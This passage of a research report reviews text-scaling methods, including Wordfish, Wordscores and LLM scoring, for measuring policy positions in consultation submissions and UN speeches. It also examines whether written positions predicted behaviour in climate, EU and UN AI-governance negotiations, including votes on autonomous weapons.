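The best evidence on consultation replies comes from the European Commission's consultations, which ask companies, campaign groups and governments for their views before the Commission proposes laws. To find out which lobbyists get their way, Klüver (2009) planned to estimate each group's position from its submission and compare it with the final policy. In a case study, Wordscores, Wordfish and hand-coding gave highly correlated positions, and Klüver then used Wordfish across 15 policy issues.

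Bunea and Ibenskas (2015), in *Quantitative text analysis and the study of EU lobbying and interest groups*, objected that such submissions don't fit the method's assumptions. Wordfish assumes that the texts come from similar kinds of authors, serve the same purpose, use the same terminology and express positions that differ along a single dimension. A consultation on car emissions brings in carmakers, environmental groups and governments, who write about different parts of the proposal in different vocabularies. When Bunea and Ibenskas compared automated and human coding of the submissions on CO₂ from cars, the results matched only to a limited extent and led to different conclusions about who had lobbied successfully.

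Klüver (2015), in *The promises of quantitative text analysis in interest group research*, replied that none of these objections prevents researchers from using the method. Bunea and Ibenskas returned to the subject in *Estimating Interest Groups' Policy Positions through Content Analysis* (2016), arguing that the choice between human and automated coding should depend on the documents and the research question.

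In *Poisson Scaling of Interest Group Positions from Text in EU Consultations*, Egerod (2016) tried to find out when Wordfish, a method that places texts on a scale by how often they use different words, orders submissions correctly. He hand-coded 151 submissions to three consultations on financial regulation and compared their order with Wordfish's. He then reran Wordfish after removing a few submissions at a time, keeping those from the most common type of organisation. Over 46 runs, the average rank correlation with the hand-coding was 0.28, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlations ranged from −0.34 to 0.87.

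With all the submissions included, the correlation was negative in two of the three consultations, though not significantly so. It rose as he narrowed the submissions to more similar authors. After he controlled for other factors, the correlation was higher with longer texts and with more texts. He calculated that raising the average length from about 860 words to 1,500 would add about 0.26 to the correlation.

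Those conclusions need some caution because the 46 runs reuse the same three sets of documents, so they are not independent tests, and one person coded the benchmark. More importantly, Egerod could identify the best runs only because he had already coded everything by hand. A researcher who used Wordfish to avoid hand-coding would not know whether a given run had scored 0.87 or −0.34 against the benchmark.

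Governments' AI submissions fit the assumptions better than lobbyists' submissions in one respect, because they all come from the same type of author. They do worse on sample size, since the UN's 2025 round on military AI received 31 national replies, fewer than any of Egerod's consultations. One failure in Egerod's study seems especially likely to recur. Wordfish misplaced a Bulgarian association of fund managers that had spent most of its paper describing how Bulgaria applied the existing rules. Governments also often fill their submissions with accounts of their own AI strategies, which reveal little about what they want from an international agreement.

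Errors in the estimated positions carry over into any later analysis that uses them. Egerod simulated a study of what explains lobbying success in which success was badly measured, and the estimated effects were much too close to zero. A researcher studying AI submissions might similarly conclude that wealth or alliances make no difference to governments' views when they do.

### Fifty years of speeches

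The UN General Debate is better material for scaling than any consultation, because almost every member state speaks every year. Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov's *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data* describes a collection of 7,314 speeches from 1970 to 2014, averaging 123 sentences each.

They argue that these speeches are freer than votes in the General Assembly, where governments come under pressure from donors and voting blocs. A spokesperson for the German mission called the speeches "the most sovereign thing that a country does" at the UN. In 2014 Antigua and Barbuda used its speech to complain that the United States had ignored a trade ruling in its favour. Another study of the same collection, *Disunited Nations?* (2018), describes two states that disagreed openly in their speeches but much less obviously in their votes.

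A government that speaks more freely isn't necessarily sincere. President Obama attacked Iran as a violent and unaccountable regime in his 2012 speech, then offered diplomacy in his 2013 speech. Secret talks with Iran were going on at the time. Baturo and his co-authors take the change as a sign that the speeches are strategic. A scale would show the change in American wording, and a researcher might well read it as a change in what the United States wanted.

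Their two tests of the collection are closer to demonstrations than to validation. In the first, they ran Wordscores on the 2014 speeches, with the American speech set at +1 and the Russian one at −1, and mapped the results. The scale measures whatever differences in wording separated those two speeches, so a country could score closer to the United States just by mentioning the same crises. In the second, they used *correspondence analysis*, which finds several dimensions at once, each accounting for as much as possible of the variation left over by the earlier ones. They added the resulting positions to an earlier study of which states signed agreements not to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court, and present this only as an illustration.

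The average speech in the collection also shrank from about 8,200 words in 1970 to about 1,450 in 2014, though the purpose of the speeches stayed the same. A scale fitted to the whole period could easily reflect this change in how diplomats write, and a comparison of AI submissions from 2023 and 2026 has a smaller version of the same problem.

### Asking a language model

A language model can place a sentence on a scale by its meaning. In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2023) give a model one sentence or social media post at a time and ask it to place the text on a scale from 0 to 100, for example from extremely left to extremely right. The model can answer "NA" if the text is unrelated to the scale. They then average the numerical answers to get the position of the whole text.

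They tested this in four ways:

- 899 posts by members of the US Congress, against ratings by members of the public
- about 100 senators, each placed by the average of 100 posts, against positions inferred from their votes
- 18 British manifestos, against expert coding
- 36 European Parliament speeches in ten languages, against coding by online workers

The best models' scores correlated with these benchmarks at above 0.90 and were generally more accurate than those of classifiers trained on large amounts of data. Scoring the posts with the most expensive model cost $1.50, compared with £1,626 for human raters. Splitting the manifestos into sentences worked better than submitting each one whole. Le Mens and Gallego still recommend validating the method in each new field, and they warn that models perform better in some languages than others. Other papers have used the method too. *How Green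 Is Your Manifesto?* (2026), for example, uses a panel of several models to score environmental positions in the 2024 European elections.

Averaging can mislead for AI submissions because it drops the sentences marked "NA". Suppose one government writes a single alarming sentence about engineered viruses, which the model scores at 95 for concern about catastrophe, and 29 sentences about unrelated matters, which the model marks "NA". That government's average is 95. Another government writes ten sentences that score 95 and ten about milder risks that score 35, so its average is 65. The first looks much more worried, although the second wrote ten times as many sentences about catastrophe. Researchers therefore need to report the number of scored sentences along with the average.

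The more serious danger, which the previous section described for classifiers, is that the model scores a country from what it learned in training instead of from the submission. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) deliberately tells models to score political actors "from your own knowledge", which is useful where texts are scarce. But if the aim is to learn something from a submission, this prior knowledge distorts the result. Le Mens and Gallego have the model read texts instead of judging politicians by name, and they point out that this also works for politicians the model has little information about.

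Labels change models' answers. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), models judged statements more positively when they were labelled with the name of an Austrian party on the left, and more negatively when the party was on the right. In an earlier study, human coders reacted this way only to parties at the extremes.

Countries seem to have a similar effect. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 5,600 pairs of prompts about violations of international law, in which the two countries swapped roles and all other facts stayed the same. Every model treated pairs of rivals, such as Russia and Ukraine, less evenly than pairs of friendly or invented countries. The study tested legal analysis, not scaling, so it only suggests what would happen with submissions.

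Removing a country's name is not enough to stop a model from identifying it. When Abboud and colleagues removed only the names from conflict scenarios, a model could still pick out both countries from a list in about 45 per cent of them. Hiding capitals, leaders, nationalities and characteristic places as well cut this to about 10 per cent.

The content of some texts reveals their author. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) masked the names in posts by three Spanish party leaders, but the content of 46 per cent of the posts still made at least one of the three an implausible author, for instance because the writer spoke for the government.

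Masking can also remove information a reader should use. Abboud and colleagues found that the judging model's leaning moved towards balance for 11 of 24 countries once the names were hidden. They couldn't tell whether masking had removed prejudice or relevant knowledge. "We cannot accept new restrictions" means something different coming from a country under export controls than from one that imposes them.

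A researcher can measure how much a government's name affects a model's score by swapping labels. Suppose a bland sentence about responsible innovation scores 40 with no label, 55 when labelled British and 38 when labelled Peruvian. The 17-point gap between the two labelled versions can't come from the sentence. The researcher can also ask the model to score each government without any text. If the scores for named texts follow these guesses much more closely than the scores for masked texts do, the model is relying on memory. Le Mens and Gallego used models from 2024 and earlier. Current models should read a sentence better, but they probably also know more about each government, so this test matters more now.

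### One dimension or two?

All the examples so far, and the emphasis score in the previous section, put catastrophic risk at one end of a scale and development at the other. This treats the two as opposites, which they may not be.

A government that cares a great deal about both catastrophic risk and capacity can get the same score as one that cares about neither. Suppose a coastal state with cheap hydropower and a busy port wants data centres, but also fears that somebody will use AI to design a virus that would reach it within days. Its submission uses "catastrophic" 15 times and "capacity" 24 times. A second government has little interest in AI, and its submission of the same length uses the words 5 and 8 times. With the Wordscores values from the worked example, the first gets 15 × 0.8 − 24 × 0.5 = 0 and the second gets 5 × 0.8 − 8 × 0.5 = 0. Pakistan, which supports pacing AI and objects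 to gatekeeping, may be a real example of a government that cares about both.

A negotiator using a single scale would classify the coastal state as "neutral", although it is an ideal partner for a deal that combines controls on dangerous models with money for computing.

To test whether a single scale is enough, a researcher can score each government's concern with risk and with development separately, then see how the two scores vary together across governments. If a higher score on risk nearly always comes with a lower score on development, one dimension is enough. If the scores have little relation, two are needed. But the scoring method can accidentally determine the result. Measuring each subject's share of the text pushes the correlation down, because more text on one leaves a smaller share for the other. Counting sentences pushes it up, because long submissions have more sentences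 on everything. Having people read each whole submission and rate the two concerns separately from 0 to 10 avoids both effects but is more subjective.

Correspondence analysis automatically produces a second dimension, but it makes its dimensions uncorrelated. Concern about catastrophe and demand for development may well be correlated, for example because both vary with a country's wealth. If so, neither dimension will match either of them closely.

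Däubler and Benoit have a more promising method. They applied a variant of Wordfish to counts of hand-coded categories from party manifestos, instead of to raw words, to learn which policies go with left and right without deciding beforehand. Applying this method to AI submissions would show whether sentences on catastrophe and sentences on access fall at opposite ends of the scale. It would also remove the effects of translation and drafting style, except where these misled the coders.

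### Checks before using a scale on AI submissions

The basic check is whether the scale agrees with people who coded the same texts by hand before anyone had seen the scale. With 31 replies, a measured correlation of 0.7 means the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.84. The scale should also agree with the hand coding within groups. If European governments cluster at one end and African governments at the other, the overall correlation can be very high even if the scale orders the European ones at random. Le Mens and Gallego report correlations within each party for this reason.

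With Wordfish, the researcher should then read the words with the largest weights. If they are "pathogen" and "irreversible" at one end and "skills" and "infrastructure" at the other, the scale is probably about the right subject. If they are "delegation", "programme" and the names of ministries, the scale reflects differences in how the submissions were drafted.

The positions should also correlate only weakly with the reply's length, its original language, and the ministry that wrote it. Some correlation is acceptable if there is a reason for it. For example, defence ministries may really worry more about weapons. But the researcher then has to show that the scale still separates replies from the same kind of ministry.

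The ranking of governments should hold up under small changes, such as deleting copied passages, leaving out each government in turn, merging spellings such as "program" and "programme", or using a different language model. If a government moves from fifth to twentieth when Austria is left out of the sample, its position is not usable. Rankings produced by language models should also pass the label-swapping test.

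A researcher can test the scale by running the same procedure on the same governments' statements about an unrelated subject, such as landmines. If the governments come out in the same order, the scale is measuring drafting habits or membership of a bloc, and it should not go into a paper about AI risk.

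## Did written positions predict behaviour in earlier international negotiations?

There is little evidence that they did, mainly because researchers have seldom tested it. Most studies of climate and EU talks compare one record of a government's position with another, such as its submissions with an interview. The closest thing to a test is a set of forecasts of the 2015 Paris climate agreement, which drew on 185 written submissions and statements. Guessing the middle of every scale would have been about as accurate as the best bargaining model that used these documents.

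### What counts as a prediction

A text can predict behaviour only if it was written beforehand and the researcher builds the forecast without using that behaviour. If a researcher looks at who signed an agreement, finds the words that signatories used more often and reports that these words "predict" signing, the result describes that one agreement and may fail for the next. Researchers can guard against this by building the method on some cases and testing it on others. Keeping a few governments for the test isn't enough, because members of a bloc copy one another. It is better to keep a whole bloc or a whole negotiation.

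The forecast also has to be more accurate than a simple one that ignores the text and uses, for example, the government's past votes, its bloc or its income. Most European governments will sign most agreements that the EU supports, which can be predicted without reading their submissions.

The *Brier score* measures how far a set of forecasts missed. For each government, the researcher takes the forecast probability p that it would act, say by signing, and the outcome o, which is 1 if it signed and 0 if it didn't, and averages the squared differences:

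Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Here are invented forecasts for five governments, one set based on their blocs and the other on their submissions.

| Government | Signed? | Forecast from bloc | Squared error | Forecast from text | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| B | yes | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
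| C | yes | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | yes | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| E | no | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Average | | | 0.08 | | 0.12 |

The *skill score* compares the two:

skill = 1 − (text score ÷ baseline score) = 1 − 0.12/0.08 = −0.5

A skill of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than the baseline, and a negative number means the researcher would have done better to ignore the text. In this example, the text improved the prediction for A, which had written a strong submission, but worsened it for C, which submitted a vague one and then signed with the rest of its bloc.

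In practice a researcher knows a government's bloc as well as its text, so it is more useful to test whether the text improves a forecast based on the bloc. Averaging the text and bloc forecasts for each government gives a Brier score of 0.093, which is still worse than using the bloc alone.

Five governments are far too few to settle the question. The text's disadvantage averages 0.04 per government, but it varies so much between them that the standard error is about 0.05. If the average and variation stayed the same, it would take about 30 governments to distinguish the gap from chance. About that many replied to the UN's 2025 consultation on military AI, but the calculation assumes that governments act independently, which members of a bloc don't.

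### Past votes as a baseline

For behaviour at the UN, the usual baseline is an *ideal point*, a position that a statistical model infers from a state's votes. Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, estimated ideal points for the years 1946 to 2012 on a single scale, which reflects each state's stance towards the US-led liberal order. Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, writes out a version of the model and applies it to votes up to 2025. State i has a hidden level of support for resolution v:

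Z = β_v θ_i + ε

Here θ_i is the state's ideal point that year, β_v measures how strongly and in which direction the resolution divides states, and ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The state votes yes if Z is above an upper threshold, votes no if Z is below a lower one, and abstains otherwise.

If a resolution has β = −1, states close to the United States tend to dislike it. With thresholds of −1 and 0, a state with an ideal point of −1 votes yes with a probability of 84 per cent. A state at 0 votes yes half the time and abstains a third of the time. A state at +2, far towards the American end, votes no with a probability of 84 per cent. These probabilities can be used directly to calculate a Brier score.

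The model estimates β and the thresholds from the votes on a resolution, so the forecaster doesn't know them before the vote. For a resolution that the General Assembly passes every year in nearly the same words, the forecaster can use last year's values. For the first resolution on a new subject, the forecaster has to use values from older resolutions that seem similar, which will often be necessary for AI.

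Counting how often two states vote alike is simpler than estimating their ideal points, but it can mislead. Chupilkin added language models to the voting record as if they were states. By raw agreement, three of the four models were closest to China among the Security Council's permanent members, because China votes yes so often that it tends to agree with any other frequent yes voter. By ideal points, those three were closest to Russia.

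High support also makes the baseline hard to beat. Chupilkin used resolutions that the Assembly adopted with a divided vote. Mexico voted yes on 92.6 per cent of them and India on 82.6 per cent. Always forecasting a yes from Mexico with a probability of 0.926 would give a Brier score of about 0.07 on those votes, and the same method would give about 0.14 for India. A submission can improve the forecast much only where governments are less predictable.

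Ideal points also have a weakness as a baseline for AI, because a government's stance towards the US-led order may have little to do with its fear of catastrophe. *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting* (Bailey and Voeten, 2018) adds a second dimension to the single one in earlier models. *Estimating State Preferences from United Nations Security Council Speeches* (Bailey, Lee and Voeten) uses speeches because the Council has few contested votes. This also means researchers have few votes to check the speech-based measure against.

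### Submissions and interviews in the climate talks

Climate researchers have the best collection of written positions. For *A political economy of positions in climate change negotiations*, Bailer and Weiler (2014) hand-coded everything that governments submitted to the UN climate talks in the two years before the 2009 Copenhagen summit. The submissions comprised 43 official documents with more than 1,600 pages of proposed legal text. They coded each government's position on how deeply rich countries should cut their emissions by 2020 and how far payments to poorer countries should be compulsory. Where a government had submitted nothing of its own, they used its group's position.

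The researchers also interviewed delegates from 56 countries about their governments' positions. Positions coded from the submissions correlated with the interview answers at 0.92 on emission cuts and 0.69 on finance. This is good evidence that the coders read the submissions correctly and that governments told researchers much the same as they had written. However, the interviews recorded positions rather than behaviour, and some took place after the summit, so the correlations don't show that the submissions predicted what governments did.

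Part of the agreement may reflect the division between rich and poor countries. On average, the industrialised countries listed in Annex I of the UN climate convention proposed cuts of 31.1 per cent for themselves, while the other countries demanded 42.2 per cent from them. Suppose that three in ten governments are in the rich group, that positions within each group have a standard deviation of 3 points, and that the two sources don't agree at all within either group. The gap between the groups would still produce a correlation of about 0.74. The actual correlation for emission cuts is 0.92, so the sources probably agree within the groups too, but much less closely.

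The difference between 0.92 and 0.69 matters for AI because submissions on AI rarely contain a number for how much risk a government would accept. To code a demand for a 40 per cent cut, coders only had to copy down the number, and Bailer and Weiler's coders agreed most on this issue. The finance scale ran from voluntary contributions to a compulsory 2 per cent of GDP, so coders had to judge where a proposal fell.

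Bailer and Weiler tried to explain countries' positions, and found that a country's vulnerability to climate change, its power and how democratic it was were among the best predictors of how close its position was to the middle of the range. Outsiders could therefore guess part of a government's position from public statistics, and a submission is useful for the part they couldn't guess.

Genovese (2013), in *States’ Interests at the Climate Change Negotiations*, avoided voluntary submissions because many countries never wrote any and those that did could choose their subjects. She instead used national communications, long reports that every party to the convention has to file. She coded 89 of them from 2001–04 and 84 from 2008–11 by hand, then ran Wordfish, a program that places texts on a scale using their word counts, on those in English. The hand-coded and Wordfish positions correlated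 at 0.70 and 0.68. Because both came from the same documents, the comparison tests the scaling method, and Genovese made no forecast.

Her scale does allow a rough check against later behaviour. She interprets it as running from concern about sovereignty to support for international integration. In the second period, the five governments at the integration end were New Zealand, Poland, Australia, the United Kingdom and Japan. In 2012 governments agreed a second round of emission targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set the first ones. Only European countries and Australia took on these targets. New Zealand did not, and neither did Japan, which had the most pro-integration score. Someone who ignored the reports and forecast that only EU members would accept targets would have made few mistakes.

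Other studies look at what governments talk about. Benjamin Bagozzi has applied topic models to countries' speeches at the yearly climate conferences. Genovese, McAlexander and Urpelainen group his work with studies that map states' positions from these statements, and they use seven years of statements to study when groups shape their members' views. Studies like these try to explain the statements rather than governments' behaviour.

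Castro (2020), in *National interests and coalition positions on climate change*, fitted a topic model to 222 submissions made from 2013 to 2018 by the Like-Minded Developing Countries and its members. The group includes China, India, Saudi Arabia and Bolivia. It made no joint submission on forests. Bolivia sent five texts promoting a scheme that did not rely on carbon markets, Malaysia gave the scheme qualified support, and Ecuador didn't mention it. The group failed to agree where its members' wording differed, but Castro saw both in the same documents, so this is an explanation after the fact, not a prediction.

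Two members also left the group, the Philippines in December 2014 and Argentina a year later. A researcher could check whether their earlier submissions had drifted from the group's while those of the remaining members had not. Argentina left under a new government, however, and nobody could have predicted the election result from the old government's submissions.

### The Paris forecasts

Sprinz, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (*Predicting Paris*, 2016) published forecasts of the Paris conference's outcome in October and November 2015, before it began. They divided the negotiations into 13 issues, such as the legal form of targets and the volume of finance, and put the possible outcomes of each on a scale from 0 to 100. They placed 16 countries and groups on these scales using the 185 documents, interviews with negotiators and their own knowledge. They also judged how much each issue mattered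 to each party, partly from how often and how strongly the party's texts took a position on it.

They used these estimates in two models. In the *Exchange Model*, parties give way on issues they care less about in return for support on those they care more about. One version allows any trade, and the other allows only trades between related issues. In the *Predictioneer's Game*, pairs of parties make proposals on one issue at a time and can compromise or try to coerce each other. Separately, 38 experts answered a survey about what they expected.

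The table gives each method's average error. The skill scores and the row for a constant guess of 50 are additional calculations from the published outcomes. The skill scores use the formula above, with average errors in place of Brier scores.

| Forecast | Average error (points) | Skill against guessing 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 38 experts | 14.9 | 0.21 |
| Exchange Model, related issues only | 18.6 | 0.01 |
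| Guess of 50 on every issue | 18.8 | 0 |
| Predictioneer's Game | 19.5 | −0.04 |
| Typical single expert | 20.8 | −0.10 |
| Exchange Model, any trade | 24.4 | −0.29 |

A baseline of 50 is somewhat arbitrary, because the middle of a scale depends on how the researchers drew it. But it is also very undemanding, and the models did not clearly beat it. Sprinz and colleagues report no statistically significant differences between the two models, or between the models and the averaged experts. Significant differences were very unlikely with only 13 issues, which were also linked to one another.

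One of the models' largest errors was on the volume of climate finance. They predicted roughly $200 billion to $300 billion a year, but in the agreement countries promised only an unspecified increase above $100 billion, which the experts had guessed almost exactly. The models may have overshot, even though they gave extra weight to richer countries' influence, because poorer countries had a reason to ask for a lot when richer ones would pay.

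Unclear positions may have caused another of the models' errors. Brazil and China took no clear position on a goal for 2050, and the models predicted a goal of 47 to 69 points, where 50 means halving emissions. The outcome was 10. If the parties that wrote about a goal were mostly those that wanted one, any method that relied on their texts would predict too strong a goal. But Brazil and China were also unclear about 2100, and the models came within about 11 points of the outcome for that year, while the experts missed by 47. So written positions sometimes contained information that the experts lacked.

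The test also has flaws that could favour or hurt any of the methods. The team revised its inputs slightly after the conference to make the methods comparable, though it reports that the main findings didn't change. It also had to score the outcome itself, because only six of the 12 outside experts it asked replied, and they disagreed by more than 20 points on eight of the 13 issues.

These forecasts cover what the parties would agree on collectively. The models also predict how each party will shift during the talks, which is closer to what a reader of submissions wants to know. But Sprinz and colleagues could not check those predictions because the talks were largely closed.

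### Who gets what they asked for

Weiler (2012), in *Determinants of bargaining success in the climate change negotiations*, compared the positions of 58 countries on eight issues with the agreement that governments reached in Cancún in December 2010. The positions came from interviews with delegates held before that agreement. The score for success was

success = 100 × (1 − distance from position to outcome ÷ largest possible distance)

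Countries with extreme positions did worse, which Weiler calls probably the strongest finding. The United States had the second most extreme positions in the data and one of the lowest scores. This is partly arithmetic, because if talks end near the average position, a country that starts far from the average will also be far from the outcome. Extreme positions help predict which countries will be disappointed, but not how they will respond.

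Weiler also measured how much each issue mattered to a country by the issue's share of that country's statements in the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, a daily report of who said what in the talks. Researchers might compute similar emphasis scores from governments' submissions on AI. This measure did not significantly predict whether a country got its way on an issue, although it seemed to help countries that also bargained cooperatively. Weiler estimated all this from the same 58 countries, so even the positive results still need testing on a later agreement.

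Researchers studying the EU have gone furthest in forecasting outcomes from positions. Robert Thomson and Frans Stokman, who later worked on the Paris forecasts, edited *The European Union Decides* (2006) with Christopher Achen and Thomas König. The book covers 162 disputed issues in 66 proposals for EU laws. The researchers interviewed officials and other experts, who placed each government on a scale from 0 to 100 for each issue and rated how much the issue mattered to it. Contributors then used these numbers to predict the content of the laws.

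A simple average did about as well as the best of the more elaborate models:

predicted outcome = Σ cᵢsᵢxᵢ / Σ cᵢsᵢ

Here xᵢ is a government's position, sᵢ the salience of the issue to it and cᵢ its influence. Suppose three equally influential governments take positions of 100, 40 and 20, with saliences of 20, 80 and 50. The predicted outcome is 41, compared with a plain average of 53, because the issue is least salient to the government with the highest position.

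These forecasts relied on experts rather than public texts. An expert speaking in confidence can say that a minister barely cares about a clause, and Bailer and Weiler note that this kind of information, called salience, is hard to get from documents. The EU results therefore suggest how well forecasts can do with good information on positions and salience, and forecasts based on public submissions would probably do worse. Researchers have disagreed about what the EU data imply for individual governments. Weiler cites some studies that find gains and losses balance out over many issues, and others that find consistent winners.

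Trade talks provide fewer clear outcomes to test predictions against. The World Trade Organization's Doha Round, which began in 2001, never produced an overall agreement. Its talks on fisheries subsidies did produce one in 2022, and each member then had to decide whether to accept it. A researcher could score the proposals members submitted before 2022, forecast which members would accept early, and compare the accuracy of that forecast with one based on region and the size of each member's fishing industry.

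### Saying, signing and complying

A government's submission should predict what it says in negotiations better than it predicts its other behaviour, because the same officials often write both the submission and the speaking notes. Before the Copenhagen climate summit, according to accounts that Bailer and Weiler cite, negotiators repeated their well-known positions in meeting after meeting. But a forecast that each government would say the same as last time would have been equally accurate. Researchers could instead test whether new statements in a submission appear in the next round of talks, using data like that of Paula Castro and others, who coded the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin* to record how governments align with one another in debate.

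Voting and signing involve more people than writing a submission does. A foreign ministry weighs its allies, the final wording and what it has been promised elsewhere, none of which was settled when it wrote the submission. The climate talks decide by consensus, so there are almost no votes to predict. *The politicization of the climate* (Castro and Kammerer, 2016) examines how the division between Annex I countries and the rest affected the negotiations. Any forecast from climate texts should have to be more accurate than one based on that division alone.

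Compliance comes last and depends on people who may never have seen the submission. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. Canada joined but left just before the end of the first period in which it had to meet a target. Bailer and Weiler also cite research finding that democracies make stronger environmental commitments than other states but don't necessarily achieve better environmental results. A government can mean what it writes and still fail to get it through parliament, or lose office first.

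Compliance with vague agreements is hard to score. One member of a large negotiating team told Sprinz and colleagues that much of a conference in May 2016 was spent working out what the Paris texts meant. When it is unclear what a government promised, researchers can't tell whether its submission predicted that it would keep the promise.

### What carries over to AI

Climate submissions before Copenhagen proposed wording for a treaty, so a government that misstated its aims risked getting the wrong treaty. A reply to a UN form on AI carries no such risk. For this reason, we should expect AI submissions to predict behaviour less well than climate submissions did.

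The error in predicting finance at Paris would probably recur in AI talks. Many governments ask for money and computing power for AI, and a few would have to provide them, so the average request will overstate what they agree to. Submissions could also understate support for a safety agreement, because a government that doesn't mention catastrophic risk, like the island state in the earlier example, may still sign one. Both errors are predictable, but a forecaster could correct for them only after seeing them in at least one completed round of AI talks.

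AI texts may improve predictions more than climate texts did. Climate negotiators had spent two decades in fixed groups, so a government's position was easy to guess from its group. On AI, governments have less history and looser blocs, so predictions made without the texts should be less accurate, which leaves the texts more room to improve them. This advantage may shrink as governments cast more votes and sign more agreements.

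## Have submissions on AI predicted votes, signatures and alliances?

Submissions on AI have only partly predicted what governments did later, and nobody seems to have published a proper test. The longest record is on autonomous weapons, where governments' 2024 submissions were a poor guide to their General Assembly votes but a better guide to who would resist a treaty two years later. On civilian AI, the most divisive vote so far, in November 2026, seems to have depended more on the sponsor and the procedure than on what governments had written about AI.

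### Autonomous weapons

The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Each draft goes to the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then to the full Assembly, which voted as follows.

| Vote | Yes | No | Abstained | Yes, as share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | 91% |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | 90% |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | 93% |

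Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* appears to give the committee's count for autumn 2026. At the same stage in 2025, 156 states voted yes.

A forecast of yes for every voting state in 2025, made without reading any submissions, would have been right 93 per cent of the time, so reading them could have added at most seven points. A better test is how many of the 13 states that withheld a yes a reader could have identified, and how many others the reader would have wrongly flagged. At most ten of the 13 could have been identified from their submissions, because Burundi, Iran and Saudi Arabia have no text of their own in the UN's 2024 annex.

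The submissions differed much more than the votes did. By Stop Killer Robots' count, 35 of 58 replies clearly backed a binding treaty and 47 backed some form of prohibition or regulation. About two in five replies did not clearly support a treaty, but only one in 14 voting states did not vote yes in 2025. Here are seven governments whose submissions or votes were unusual.

| Government | Reply in 2024 | Vote in December 2025 |
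|---|---|---|
| Argentina | supports a treaty | abstained |
| Australia | opposes negotiating a treaty now | yes |
| Canada | undecided on a treaty | yes |
| China | ban only "unacceptable" weapons | abstained |
| Israel | such weapons may serve humanitarian purposes | no |
| Russia | opposes a new treaty | no |
| United States | opposes a new treaty | no |

The obvious rule is that a government will vote yes if it favours a treaty and won't otherwise. This rule correctly predicts the votes of Israel, Russia and the United States, but not those of Argentina, Australia and Canada. China's reply is ambiguous because it proposed a legal ban on some weapons but warned that broad restrictions could undermine legitimate defence.

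The rule fails partly because the resolutions don't create a treaty. The first was a request for views, and later ones set up consultations. Australia can think a treaty premature and still vote for more talks. Argentina is harder to explain, because its reply and its abstention came from the same president's government. Its votes on other issues may be a better clue than its reply. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) shows that only Argentina, Israel and the United States voted against a text on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, which 171 states supported.

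The submissions were better predictors when governments later decided the same question they had been asked. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the arms-control treaty under which governments have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade, had to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia led to a watered-down agreement, which left open whether any future measures would be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also names those two governments. Both had opposed a treaty in their 2024 replies, so a reader of the replies would have forecast this correctly. The success is less impressive because anyone who remembered the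 previous ten years of talks would have made the same forecast.

Votes on single paragraphs would be a better test than votes on whole resolutions, because they divide governments more. Japan's 2025 resolution on nuclear disarmament passed the committee by 145 votes to 5, with 28 abstentions. In 18 separate votes on its paragraphs, the number of states in favour ranged from 94 to 153. The paragraph with the least support had 2 votes against and 58 abstentions, so predicting that every state would vote yes would have been wrong for about four in ten participating states. Delegations can ask for such votes on AI texts too.

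Some recorded votes are also mistakes. Micronesia, Nepal and Serbia told the United Nations that they had meant to vote in favour of a 2025 draft in the Second Committee, which handles economic questions. With only a dozen or so informative cases in a vote, three such errors could reverse a study's finding, so researchers should use the votes countries say they intended.

### The United States changes its vote

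The United States voted for the autonomous-weapons resolutions of 2023 and 2024 and against the one of 2025. Its stated position on the main question did not change, since it opposed a treaty throughout. The obvious explanation is that President Trump replaced President Biden in January 2025. The wider record supports this, with some complications.

| Date | Decision | President | What the US did |
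|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | declaration of the British AI summit | Biden | signed |
| December 2024 | autonomous weapons | Biden | voted yes |
| February 2025 | statement of the Paris AI summit | Trump | refused to sign |
| August 2025 | creation of the UN's AI panel and Dialogue | Trump | let it pass without a vote |
| December 2025 | autonomous weapons | Trump | voted no |
| February 2026 | appointment of the panel's members | Trump | voted no |
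| February 2026 | declaration of the New Delhi AI summit | Trump | endorsed it |
| November 2026 | Russian draft on AI governance | Trump | objected and voted no |

No one could have predicted the winner of the November 2024 US election from any text the Biden administration sent that spring. At most, a researcher could have limited the period each forecast covered and put less trust in forecasts for countries with an election coming.

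The same US administration accepted some texts and rejected others. The most puzzling case is its acceptance of the text creating the AI panel, because it could have objected. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, on the day the panel was created the United States cast the only vote against a text on cooperation between the UN and a group of former Soviet states. Six months later it opposed the list of people who would sit on the panel.

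American opposition also grew within the president's term, and on subjects unrelated to AI. In October 2026 the First Committee approved a resolution against the illicit trade in small arms by 178 votes to 1. *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the United States cast the one vote against and that the committee had approved the resolution without a vote every year from 2022 to 2025. A change of administration can't explain the shift, because it happened between 2025 and 2026. The small-arms vote would have been a better guide to an American vote on AI in 2026 than the American submission of 2024.

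### Military AI

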